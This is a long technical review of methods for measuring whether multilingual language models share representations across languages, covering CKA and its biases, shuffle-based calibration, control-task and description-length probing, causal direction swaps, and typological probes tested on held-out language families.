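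Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They showed that measures unaffected by any reversible linear change, such as canonical correlation analysis, can't distinguish between sets of vectors with at least as many dimensions as items. CKA doesn't have this problem, and it could match the corresponding layers of networks that started from different random values. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) used single-language and bilingual models to compute CKA between English sentences and their French, German, Russian and Chinese translations. For all four language pairs, CKA had a correlation above 0.9 with how well the sentences could be aligned.

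In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA. Mitra and Kumar take this as evidence that CKA corrects the problem, but CKA averaged 0.9997 for both French and German, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less, so there was almost no variation for length to explain.

They interpret 0.9997 as nearly complete convergence between the languages, but a missing centring step is a more likely explanation. Their printed formula has no such step, and they write that linear CKA is not "translation-invariant", meaning that adding a constant vector to one set changes the score. Centring would remove that constant. Without centring, a strong shared direction μ makes every entry of K about equal to ‖μ‖². The same happens in L, and two tables of nearly constant numbers have a cosine close to 1 whatever the texts are about.

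Centring alone would not have made the values informative. CKA needs matching items, so the comparison was limited to tokens that occur in both sentences of a pair, with a minimum of three. These are often names, numbers and punctuation marks, whose vectors start out identical in both languages. There were also far fewer items than the 4,096 dimensions of each vector, and standard CKA is then close to 1 even for random data.

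Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. If both sets have N items and P dimensions, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Ten items with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.997, and 2,000 items would score 0.67. These scores are inflated because, in high dimensions, a random vector's dot product with itself is much larger than with any other vector, so both tables have a strong diagonal and look alike. Real embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which lowers the chance level. If the variation were spread evenly over only 50 directions, 2,000 unrelated items would score about 0.02.

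The debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Murphy and colleagues compared both versions on brain recordings and two image-recognition networks. Shuffling the recordings so they no longer matched the images hardly changed standard CKA. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly positive for unshuffled recordings. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the debiased version is still biased when researchers record only a sample of neurons. This matters less for language models, because researchers can read every number in a vector.

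Debiasing may also reduce an effect of sentence length. Short sentences have noisier averages, so their centred vectors tend to be longer. If a sentence is short in both languages, it has a large diagonal entry in both tables, which raises standard CKA even if the noise is unrelated. Leaving out the diagonal removes that contribution.

Even a perfect estimate of CKA may not measure what a researcher wants to know about languages. Suppose language A represents "water", "fire", "hot" and "cold" as (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and language B uses the opposite vector for each word. B's vector for "water" is then the same as A's vector for "fire". CKA is still 1, because reversing every vector in B leaves the dot products between them unchanged. But a classifier trained to recognise "water" in A would choose "fire" in B.

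*Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* makes this objection more generally. A classifier trained on English assigns weights to particular neurons, so it works in French only if those neurons behave similarly there. The paper therefore proposes averaging the correlations between each neuron's values in the two languages, which would give −1 in the example above. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that its own neuron-based score tracks task performance and transfer better than CKA does. Holmström and colleagues found only a weak link between CKA and transfer.

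Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing separately trained models, because each model's orientation is arbitrary. Two languages in the same model share one set of weights, so a rotation between them is a real difference. CKA ignores this difference and measures only whether sentences are arranged in the same pattern in both languages. Even that measurement needs centred data, debiasing and a shuffled baseline.

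### When a training objective raises the score

The problem with CKA can be worse when researchers train a model to increase its CKA score. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained Pythia models to arrange 627 sentences the same way as the brain activity of people who had read them. In the smallest model, CKA with the brain data rose from 0.095 to 0.337.

Models trained on shuffled brain data, or on random noise of the same rank, still reached a score of 0.31. Across three model sizes, these controls recovered 83% to 92% of the score. Pairing each sentence with the correct brain response accounted for between 0.03 and 0.07. This contribution was reliably above zero, but anyone who saw only the rise from 0.095 to 0.337 would have overestimated it several times over.

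Rahbar also compared the brain data with a shuffled copy of itself and got 0.204. This equals k/n, where k = 128 is the number of dimensions the data had been reduced to and n = 627 is the number of sentences. The score also matched k/n to within 1% at three other values of k, so researchers can estimate this baseline before training. The baseline applies to two datasets built in the same way, and a model can score below it, as the untrained objective did at 0.095.

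### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the pairs many times and express the observed score relative to the scores from the shuffled pairs.

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairs.
2. Shuffle the items of one set K times, and compute the score each time.
3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the correct pairs, and compute p = (1 + that count)/(K + 1).
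4. Put the observed score and the K shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold t.
5. If s is above t, report (s − t)/(s_max − t), where s_max is the highest possible score. Otherwise report 0.

If none of 200 shuffles reaches the observed score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. If the observed score is 0.60, the threshold is 0.50 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. The observed score is therefore a fifth of the way from the threshold to the maximum. A perfect match still scores 1 after calibration.

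Many researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This raises the score by chance alone, because the maximum of many values tends to be higher than a typical value. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the maximum each time, so that the baseline is also the best match among many pairs.

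### Which claims of convergence survive

They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The test uses 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model.

CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after. Neighbour overlap, the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability after calibration. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, here 10/1,023 or about 1%, and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models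 converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues argue that this comparison mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees share.

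After calibration, all 204 combinations shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues also tested requiring the models to agree on distances. Under a rule that cuts a link's weight to about 0.39 if the two models' distances differ by 10%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Stricter rules also flattened the growth with model size. They argue that models converge on relations between items at every scale, but much less on distances.

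Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree mostly repeats the local result instead of measuring global structure. The number of other shared links was still above chance, but no trend with model size was established.

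Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration disproves global convergence. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute the drop to the search over layers. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, so the highest shuffled score may come from a layer with a high chance level while the highest real score comes from another layer. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed middle layer or at the last layer, the correlation stayed positive, so the loss of the trend in CKA is not yet a reason to reject global convergence.

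Local agreement also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model in larger collections. With ten neighbours per item, overlap was 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million, which is still far above chance. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle, while in a large one it may be the same car from the same angle. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories and little fine detail. Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the fall comes from keeping the number of neighbours fixed, which means comparing ever shorter distances as the collection grows. Both groups found that overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two readings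 are close, since models that agree at a coarse scale and disagree at a fine one would produce this pattern.

The evidence thus best supports the modest claim that vision and language models agree far more than chance on which items are broadly similar. This debate concerns images and captions, so it doesn't settle how far languages share meaning inside one model. But the method applies directly to translations, and researchers can make it stricter by shuffling only among sentences with similar lengths and similar numbers of shared tokens. Suppose a score of 0.60 has a threshold of 0.50 under ordinary shuffling and 0.58 under the stricter version. The calibrated score would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05, and most of the apparent alignment would have come from length, names and digits.

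## Whether a probe finds structure that the model has learned and uses

A probe's accuracy, like a similarity score, needs a baseline. Even if a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the model may not have learned the information in training, because the input tokens alone may be enough to predict most of the labels. The model also may not use the information when it predicts text.

Suppose a model represents the subject of a sentence by two numbers, both 1 for a plural subject and both −1 for a singular one. Only the first number affects whether the model writes "is" or "are". A probe that read only the second number would distinguish singular from plural subjects with 100% accuracy, yet changing that number would never change the verb. Researchers therefore have to change the vectors and look at the output to find out whether a model uses a property. Control tasks and untrained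 models are a starting point for finding out whether the model learned it.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how far a probe could succeed just by memorising a label for each word. They studied ELMo, an English model from 2018 with two layers that process context, using text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. Their method has four steps:

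1. Give each distinct word a random label, drawn so that each label is about as common as in the real data. "Cat" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel the whole text. "Cat" is now a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same embeddings to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

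The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe that does this well could also have memorised that "cat" is a noun.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

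The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but here it slightly reduced selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1.

Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a baseline that ran ELMo's word vectors through context layers with random weights. A linear probe got 96.6% of the real labels right on the second layer and 96.3% on the baseline, but its accuracy on random labels was 65.2% on the second layer and 75.7% on the baseline. Individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe must get more of its accuracy there from something else, which Hewitt and Liang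 take to be properties that emerged in training. Accuracy on the real labels alone would suggest that training the context layers added almost nothing.

This argument has a gap, because predicting a random label requires identifying the exact word, while predicting a real label often requires identifying only the kind of word. If a layer made "quickly" and "slowly" harder to tell apart but kept the ending they share, accuracy would fall on the random labels and stay high on the real ones.

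### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that memorising is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also argue that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word the same label everywhere, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible probe for the control task is therefore a lookup table.

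They propose to measure how much information the embedding R carries about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the embedding. A probe's average prediction error can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that error is a lower bound on the information the embedding carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, not a deliberately weak one.

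The argument, taken to its limit, makes probing pointless. If every sentence produces different embeddings, a perfect probe could recover the sentence from them, so the embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same would hold for an untrained model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how easy the information is to extract, but don't define ease.

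They also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's embeddings gave more information about part of speech than fastText's in only five of eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations, such as whether a word is the subject or the object, BERT's gave more in all eleven, with gains of up to 12%. Part of speech is a poor test of what a model has learned from context because the word alone nearly determines it.

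The count of five is uncertain. In theory, an embedding can't contain less information than the word itself, yet BERT scored 4.2% below fastText in Turkish. The method can therefore be wrong by at least four percentage points, about as much as BERT's advantage in English (4.4%). Tokenisation may be part of the reason. BERT cuts long Turkish, Finnish and Basque words into pieces, and Pimentel and colleagues averaged the pieces, but they had a single fastText vector for each whole word. BERT did worse in all three languages. However, Korean words also have many endings, and BERT did best in Korean.

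### Measuring how quickly a probe learns

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease. Suppose Alice has the embeddings and the labels, and Bob has only the embeddings. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct all the labels. In one version, they proceed in batches:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
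2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

Encoding one of 45 labels takes 5.5 bits without a model, but only 0.04 bits if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 97%. The total number of bits is small if the probe predicts well after few examples. Real labels follow patterns that carry over to new words, while a probe has to learn each random label separately.

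The table gives results for ELMo with a large probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In the first layer, the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random labels differs by less than six points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. For the word vectors, selectivity is negative, meaning the probe is more accurate on the random labels, yet the real labels still take far fewer bits. Voita and Titov also found that the number of bits depends much less on the probe's design than accuracy does, which partly resolves the dispute over whether to use weak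 or strong probes.

The two methods can rank layers differently. The real labels take the fewest bits to encode in the first layer, while selectivity is highest in the second. Description length also doesn't distinguish between sources of regularity. If all words with a certain final token are adverbs, a probe will learn this quickly and the description length will be short, whether or not the model represents adverbs as a category.

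### Control accuracy on an untrained model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by resetting all the weights of GPT-2, an English model, to random values. They used two ordinary probes and a method they call prompting, which has no separate classifier. Prompting trains a series of vectors, placed before the text, to make the model itself produce the label.

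| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Reset GPT-2, real labels | Reset GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on random labels fell with every method, so it depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. This makes sense, because a probe can't memorise labels for words it can't tell apart. Prompting would rank worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model. On the reset model, however, it hardly beat always guessing the most common label (12.6%), which suggests that prompting learns the least by itself.

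ELMo showed the opposite pattern, with the highest accuracy on random labels when its context layers were untrained. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything. Baselines described as "untrained" can therefore differ considerably.

Combining the two controls works better than using either alone. Training raised selectivity from 3 to 41 points for the linear probe, from 2 to 24 for the probe with hidden layers, and from 5 to 20 for prompting. With all three methods, training made part of speech much easier to predict than arbitrary facts about words. This is good evidence that GPT-2 learned something relevant to part of speech, although it covers only one language.

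### What selectivity misses across languages

A probe can be selective in every language and still rely on tokens. If a tokeniser cuts English adverbs before *-ly*, that one token predicts the right label for many words. In the control task, words ending in *-ly* have unrelated labels, so the token does not help predict them. A probe that only detected *-ly* would therefore have high selectivity on adverbs. A probe trained on several languages at once could learn a separate list of endings for each script, and its selectivity would not show whether the model represents adverbs in the same way across languages.

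For a typological feature such as verb-final order, the right control gives a random label to each language rather than each word, because the real label belongs to the language. A probe that only recognises the languages would learn these random labels as easily as the real ones, so its selectivity would correctly be zero.

Selectivity is also hard to compare between languages. Hewitt and Liang point out that, except by guessing, a probe can predict a random label only for words it saw in training. Suppose 95% of the test words in language A also occur in the training text, but only 60% in language B, and guesses on the remaining words are right 20% of the time. A probe that memorised every training label would get 96% of the random labels right in A and 68% in B. If it got 90% of the real labels right in both, its selectivity would be −6 percentage points in A and 22 in B, even if the model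 had learned both languages equally well.

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and tested seven models. Their probe has one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives the selectivity of the best layer for five of the models and four of the languages.

| Model | Igbo | Hausa | Swahili | isiXhosa |
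|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 3.3 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 38.2 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 7.6 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 42.5 |
| Nguni-XLMR-large | 3.6 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 43.1 |
| AfriBERTa | −0.8 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 30.9 |
| AfroLM | 3.4 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 38.9 |

They attribute the low scores for Igbo to the models having seen little text in related languages. But AfriBERTa had no isiXhosa in its training text and still scored 30.9 on it, higher than any of the seven models scored in the other five languages, so the languages themselves must account for much of the difference.

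isiXhosa packs into one word what English spreads over several, so a test text contains many words that the probe has never seen, and accuracy on random labels has a low ceiling. Aduah and Meyer also represent each word by its first token only. isiXhosa nouns begin with a prefix that marks their class, as in *umntu* ("person") and *abantu* ("people"), so the first token may help to identify a noun while revealing little about which noun it is. Both effects would raise selectivity. Aduah and Meyer acknowledge that the choice of token can affect the results, especially in languages with many word parts.

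Comparing models within one language avoids most of this problem. AfroXLMR-large is XLM-R-large with further training on 17 African languages, and its selectivity is 2 to 7 points higher than XLM-R-large's in all six languages. The largest gain was in Luganda, which wasn't among the 17 but is related to some of them. Random labels for single words don't work well for name recognition, so Aduah and Meyer compared the trained models with versions whose weights had been reset. The trained models scored 38 to 80 points higher, so training contributed a great deal.

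### Swapping one direction between sentences

None of these results shows that a model uses what the probe finds. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested use directly. They started with pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". If b is a vector from the first sentence and s is the vector at the same place in the second, they replace b with

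b + (s·a − b·a) a

The direction a has length 1. The replacement copies the component of s along a into b and leaves the rest of b unchanged. In the opening example, b is (−1, −1) for a singular subject and s is (1, 1) for a plural one. With a = (1, 0), the new vector is (1, −1) and the model switches from "is" to "are". With a = (0, 1), the new vector is (−1, 1) and the verb stays "is", although a probe could read whether the subject is singular or plural from either component.

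Boguraev and colleagues trained a to make the model switch words, with a separate direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence. They did this for three constructions:

- agreement between subject and verb, as above
- "he" or "she" after a name, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she"
- the missing object after "what", as in "I know what she saw", compared with "I know that she saw the"

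They then applied a direction learned in one language to sentences in another. The study covers 15 languages, though not every language has every construction. It uses four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two versions of Llama 3.2.

Directions learned in one language also worked in others. At every position and in every model, they switched the expected words significantly more than they switched unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and more than directions learned for a different construction did. Because a search for the best direction can overfit only the language it was trained on, this transfer is strong evidence that the models use partly the same directions in different languages.

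### Typological distance and shared tokens

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues computed typological distance from the syntactic features in lang2vec. They scored transfer by comparing how much a swap raises the probability of the new word with how much it lowers that of the old one. The score fell by 0.32 to 1.04 for each standard deviation of distance, and the effect was highly significant at all nine positions they analysed. Language families explained the pattern less well. The amount of training text in a language, which they could check only for mGPT, had little consistent effect.

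Languages that differ more in grammar also tend to differ in other ways, though. Boguraev and colleagues measured how much the languages' tokens overlap, how many words of common origin the languages share, and how similar their grammatical features are in a second database. These measures correlated with one another and with typological distance, and the study has too few languages to separate their effects. Shared tokens could therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of it, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

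Language ancestry is just as hard to separate. The tests of verb agreement and missing objects include only Indo-European languages. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the test with "he" and "she".

It's also uncertain how much of the shared structure is syntax. "Men" differs from "man" in meaning as well as grammar, and so does "Mary" from "James". A shared direction for "more than one" or "female" would produce the same transfer, even if each language had its own mechanism for agreement. The verb directions still worked when Boguraev and colleagues tested them on "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are", so they aren't tied to particular verbs, but that doesn't rule out a shared meaning. The sentences with "that" and "what" are the best test of syntax. The directions for those sentences mostly didn't do significantly better on new words than on the unrelated words, though only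 seven languages have this construction.

Boguraev and colleagues argue that if the directions merely matched words with their translations, transfer wouldn't decline with typological distance. But a model may align translations better between similar languages, which would produce the same decline. The study shows that the models use the same directions across languages for number, gender and perhaps missing objects, but it doesn't yet show that they use a shared grammar.

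### Whether sharing metrics predict transfer

Researchers can also ask whether models whose languages look more mixed are better at carrying a skill from one language to another. Holmström and colleagues trained their 21 models on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested them in up to nine other languages. They compared the results with CKA, GMM dominance, interlingual local overlap (ILO) and average neuron correlation (ANC). For ANC, the neuron-by-neuron alternative to CKA, they ignore the sign of each correlation, so a neuron that reverses its sign between languages counts as a perfect match.

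| Metric | Rank correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

For the last column, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores only among models of the same family, which removes the effect of differences between families such as BLOOM and Qwen3. They recommend ILO because it is the only metric that passes all the checks.

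The result within families is weaker than it looks because that check doesn't control for model size. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with every increase in size, so it ranks the models exactly as their parameter counts do. The two rankings differ only in XGLM, where the largest model has the lowest ILO (0.24) and the best transfer score (0.60). Across the five XGLM models, transfer has a rank correlation of −0.10 with ILO and 0.90 with size. Any information about transfer that ILO adds beyond size therefore seems to come from differences between families, as with ANC.

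Model families differ in more than how they mix languages. OPT learned from 180 billion tokens, nearly all English, and Qwen3 from about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The transfer score is plain accuracy in the other languages, so a model that is better overall also scores higher. The correlation of 0.90 makes ILO a useful predictor across these models, but it doesn't show that mixing languages causes transfer. Von Rad and colleagues changed alignment in controlled training runs and found no clear gain in transfer, though they measured prediction error instead of task accuracy.

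All four metrics also correlate with the overlap between languages' token vocabularies, at about 0.33 to 0.41. To check whether shared tokens explain the link with transfer, Holmström and colleagues looked at individual languages within each model. Languages with higher ILO had better transfer in 20 of the 21 models. Over all 189 combinations of model and language, the correlation between ILO and transfer was 0.73 after controlling for each model's overall transfer, and 0.70 after also controlling for the tokens each language shares with English. Adding the second control lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.67 for ANC between a language and English, and from 0.43 to 0.36 for CKA. GMM dominance has no version for single languages.

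Shared tokens thus explain little of the link for ILO and ANC. The amount of training text in each language could explain more, since a model trained on more text in a language is likely to align that language better and perform better in it. Holmström and colleagues couldn't control for this because only BLOOM's makers have published detailed figures by language.

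## Whether claims about grammar and language families hold for held-out languages

Related languages inherit grammar and vocabulary from a common ancestor and often share a script. Unrelated neighbours borrow words and constructions from each other, so it is hard to tell what a probe for a typological feature has found. Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, give the example of a probe that correctly predicts that Dutch puts adjectives before nouns. The model may represent the order of adjectives and nouns, or the probe may have learned only that Dutch vocabulary resembles German vocabulary, since German was in its training data, labelled with the same word order.

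Suppose 200 languages belong to 20 families, and 90% of the languages in each family have the same word order. A probe that recognises only families will score about 90% if it is trained on half of each family and tested on the rest. If a whole family is missing from training, the probe's predictions for that family will be no better than guesses. In the verb-final example, adding Turkish and Russian was enough to separate word order from script, but separating word order from ancestry takes many unrelated families.

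### Seven pairs of related languages

In *Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders*, Choenni and Shutova (2022) looked for 25 typological features in the sentence embeddings of multilingual BERT, XLM, XLM-R and LASER, an encoder trained on translation. They chose seven pairs of closely related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Hindi and Marathi. For each feature, they trained a probe on 10,000 sentences from the first language of every pair and tested it on the second. With multilingual BERT, the probes for 11 of the features scored at least 0.99 out of 1. They concluded that all four encoders capture properties of word order, pronouns and negation.

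The study tested the probe on languages it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which language has which feature. Sentences that were translations of each other were removed, so it couldn't match content either. When the encoders' weights were randomised, the probe always gave the most common answer. These controls don't rule out the probe recognising a language's family, because all 14 languages are Indo-European and the design gives every test language a close relative in training.

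Four of multilingual BERT's perfect scores are weak evidence because they all depend on the same distinction, between Marathi and the other six test languages. The scores are for the order of subject, object and verb, the order of object and verb, the choice between prepositions and postpositions, and a combination of the last two. Always giving the most common answer scores 0.462 on each of the four, which happens when exactly one of the seven test languages differs from the rest. That language is Marathi, and Hindi is the only training language that shares its answers. Hindi and Marathi are also the only languages in the sample that use Devanagari, so a probe that detected only the script would score perfectly on all four.

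Choenni and Shutova also retrained the probe for XLM after replacing each test language's closest relative with German. It still succeeded in 48 of the 63 cases where it had succeeded before. But six of the seven test languages still had a fairly close relative in training. For example, Ukrainian had Czech and Macedonian, Spanish had Italian, and Swedish had German itself. Marathi had lost its only close relative, Hindi, and the probe failed in all three of its cases. This pattern would appear if the probe recognised families, but also if it lacked examples, since the training data without Hindi may not have contained the right answer.

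Their last experiment was meant to show that languages share the encoding of a feature. They subtracted the mean embedding of one language, such as Spanish, from the embeddings of all the others. The probe then tended to fail on languages with the same feature value as Spanish and to keep working on the rest. But we would expect this result whatever the labels stand for. Suppose a linear probe's score is w·x + b, with b small, and Spanish scores clearly above zero. Subtracting the Spanish mean then lowers every language's score by about the Spanish score. Positive scores end up near zero, where the probe's predictions are close to chance, while negative scores become more negative. When the probe had misclassified Spanish, accuracy fell for languages with the value it had wrongly assigned to Spanish, as this arithmetic predicts. Their probe has a hidden layer, so the argument is approximate,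 but they would need to repeat the experiment with a random label for each language before treating the result as strong evidence of a shared encoding.

### Bible translations in 1,295 languages

Östling and Kurfalı built a much stricter test. They used Bible translations in 1,295 languages, from a collection that covers 132 families, and trained several small models on them. Each model learns a language vector, which is one vector for a whole translation, and uses it to adjust its predictions to that language. If the model needs to know whether verbs come before objects, this vector is where it can store the answer. The models had different tasks:

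- predicting the next word
- predicting the next character
- turning one form of a noun or verb into another, such as *annotate* into *annotating*
- predicting a word's meaning from its spelling
- translating into or out of English.

For comparison, they added language vectors from two earlier studies and average embeddings from multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They also made two sets of vectors using only the similarity of word lists. These contain no information about grammar, so any success with them has to come from relatedness or contact between languages.

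They then trained linear probes to predict typological features from the vectors:

1. Pick one language at random from each family as a test language.
2. For each test language, exclude from training every language of the same family, every language in the same one of six large world regions, and every language on a list of possible contacts. The last rule covers languages such as English and Arabic, which have influenced others far away.
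3. Pick one language from each remaining family, and train the probe on these.
4. Repeat the procedure hundreds of times, each time also training a probe on shuffled labels as a baseline.

Taking only one language per family prevents large families from dominating. Two large families may happen to share a word order and also have somewhat similar vectors. A probe trained on all the hundreds of languages in one would then predict the other family's word order correctly.

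Östling and Kurfalı tested only features with data from at least 50 families, which left eight on word order or the presence of certain words and seven on prefixes and suffixes. They scored each probe by F1, averaged over the two possible answers, so guessing scores about 0.5. To show how much can be learned from the text itself, they compared the probes with a hand-made method that aligns each translation with grammatically analysed ones and counts which order is more common.

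### Which models and features passed

The model that predicts the next word did best by far on word order.

| Order of | Next-word model | Hand-made method | Did the model encode it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | 0.90 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Adposition and noun | 0.87 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Numeral and noun | 0.76 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Subject and verb | 0.70 | 0.67 | Probably in part |
| Relative clause and noun | 0.65 | 0.85 | No |
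| Adjective and noun | 0.64 | 0.85 | No |

(Adpositions are prepositions and postpositions.) The result for numerals fell to 0.68 when Östling and Kurfalı trained the probe on labels from a typological database instead of the hand-made method's labels, which cover more languages. They also detected the order of possessor and noun, but call this finding tentative because the probe's answers matched two other word-order features about equally well.

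The next-word model probably succeeded because of its input. Each word is given to it as a fixed vector from a space that all the languages share, so the input contains no letters, scripts or tokens. Words with the same meaning have similar vectors in every language, which leaves the language vector to record mainly how the language arranges them. The model that predicts characters has to use its language vectors for spelling and vocabulary, and those vectors gave no clear sign of word order.

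The models that change word forms encoded whether a language mostly uses prefixes or suffixes. Neither the two translation models nor the model that predicts meaning from spelling reached an F1 of 0.7 on any feature.

Multilingual BERT and XLM-R passed the test for one feature, the order of numeral and noun, but Östling and Kurfalı doubt that the models represent it. As far as they know, only four languages in multilingual BERT's training data put the numeral after the noun, although 56% of the world's languages with a dominant order do. A probe could therefore do fairly well by answering "numeral first" whenever the model recognises the language. Punctuation may also help the probe. Noun phrases seldom contain any, so a digit straight after a comma suggests that numerals come first. This effect should be small, because only 125 of the 1,295 languages write numbers as digits in the New Testament.

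The negative results for these two models are weaker evidence than those for the purpose-built ones. Most of the test languages weren't in their training data, and a model can hardly represent the grammar of a language it wasn't trained on. Östling and Kurfalı also used only the last layer. They couldn't have restricted the test to languages in the training data, because too few families would remain. They count 16 families in the training data of mT5, which covers nearly the same languages, and 13 of those families are mainly Eurasian. With Eurasia excluded, a probe for a Eurasian language would have about three families to train on. It is therefore close to impossible to test soundly whether models like these have typological knowledge that holds across families.

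### Why most earlier findings did not hold up

Östling and Kurfalı tested the original vectors from two earlier studies and found no clear sign of any of the features they examined. The first study, by Malaviya, Neubig and Littell in 2017, had reported features of syntax and phonology in the vectors of a translation model for 1,017 languages. The second, by Bjerva and Augenstein in 2018, had reported syntax, morphology and phonology in vectors from a character model.

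They also repeated part of their analysis without excluding related languages. The vectors made from word lists, which contain no grammar, then predicted word order much better. The character models improved similarly, so their vectors probably record mainly how similar the languages' vocabularies are. The next-word model's score for the order of object and verb hardly changed. The comparison thus distinguishes a model that encodes word order from vectors that only group related languages. An ordinary test on new languages, which leaves their relatives in the training data, would have made both look successful.

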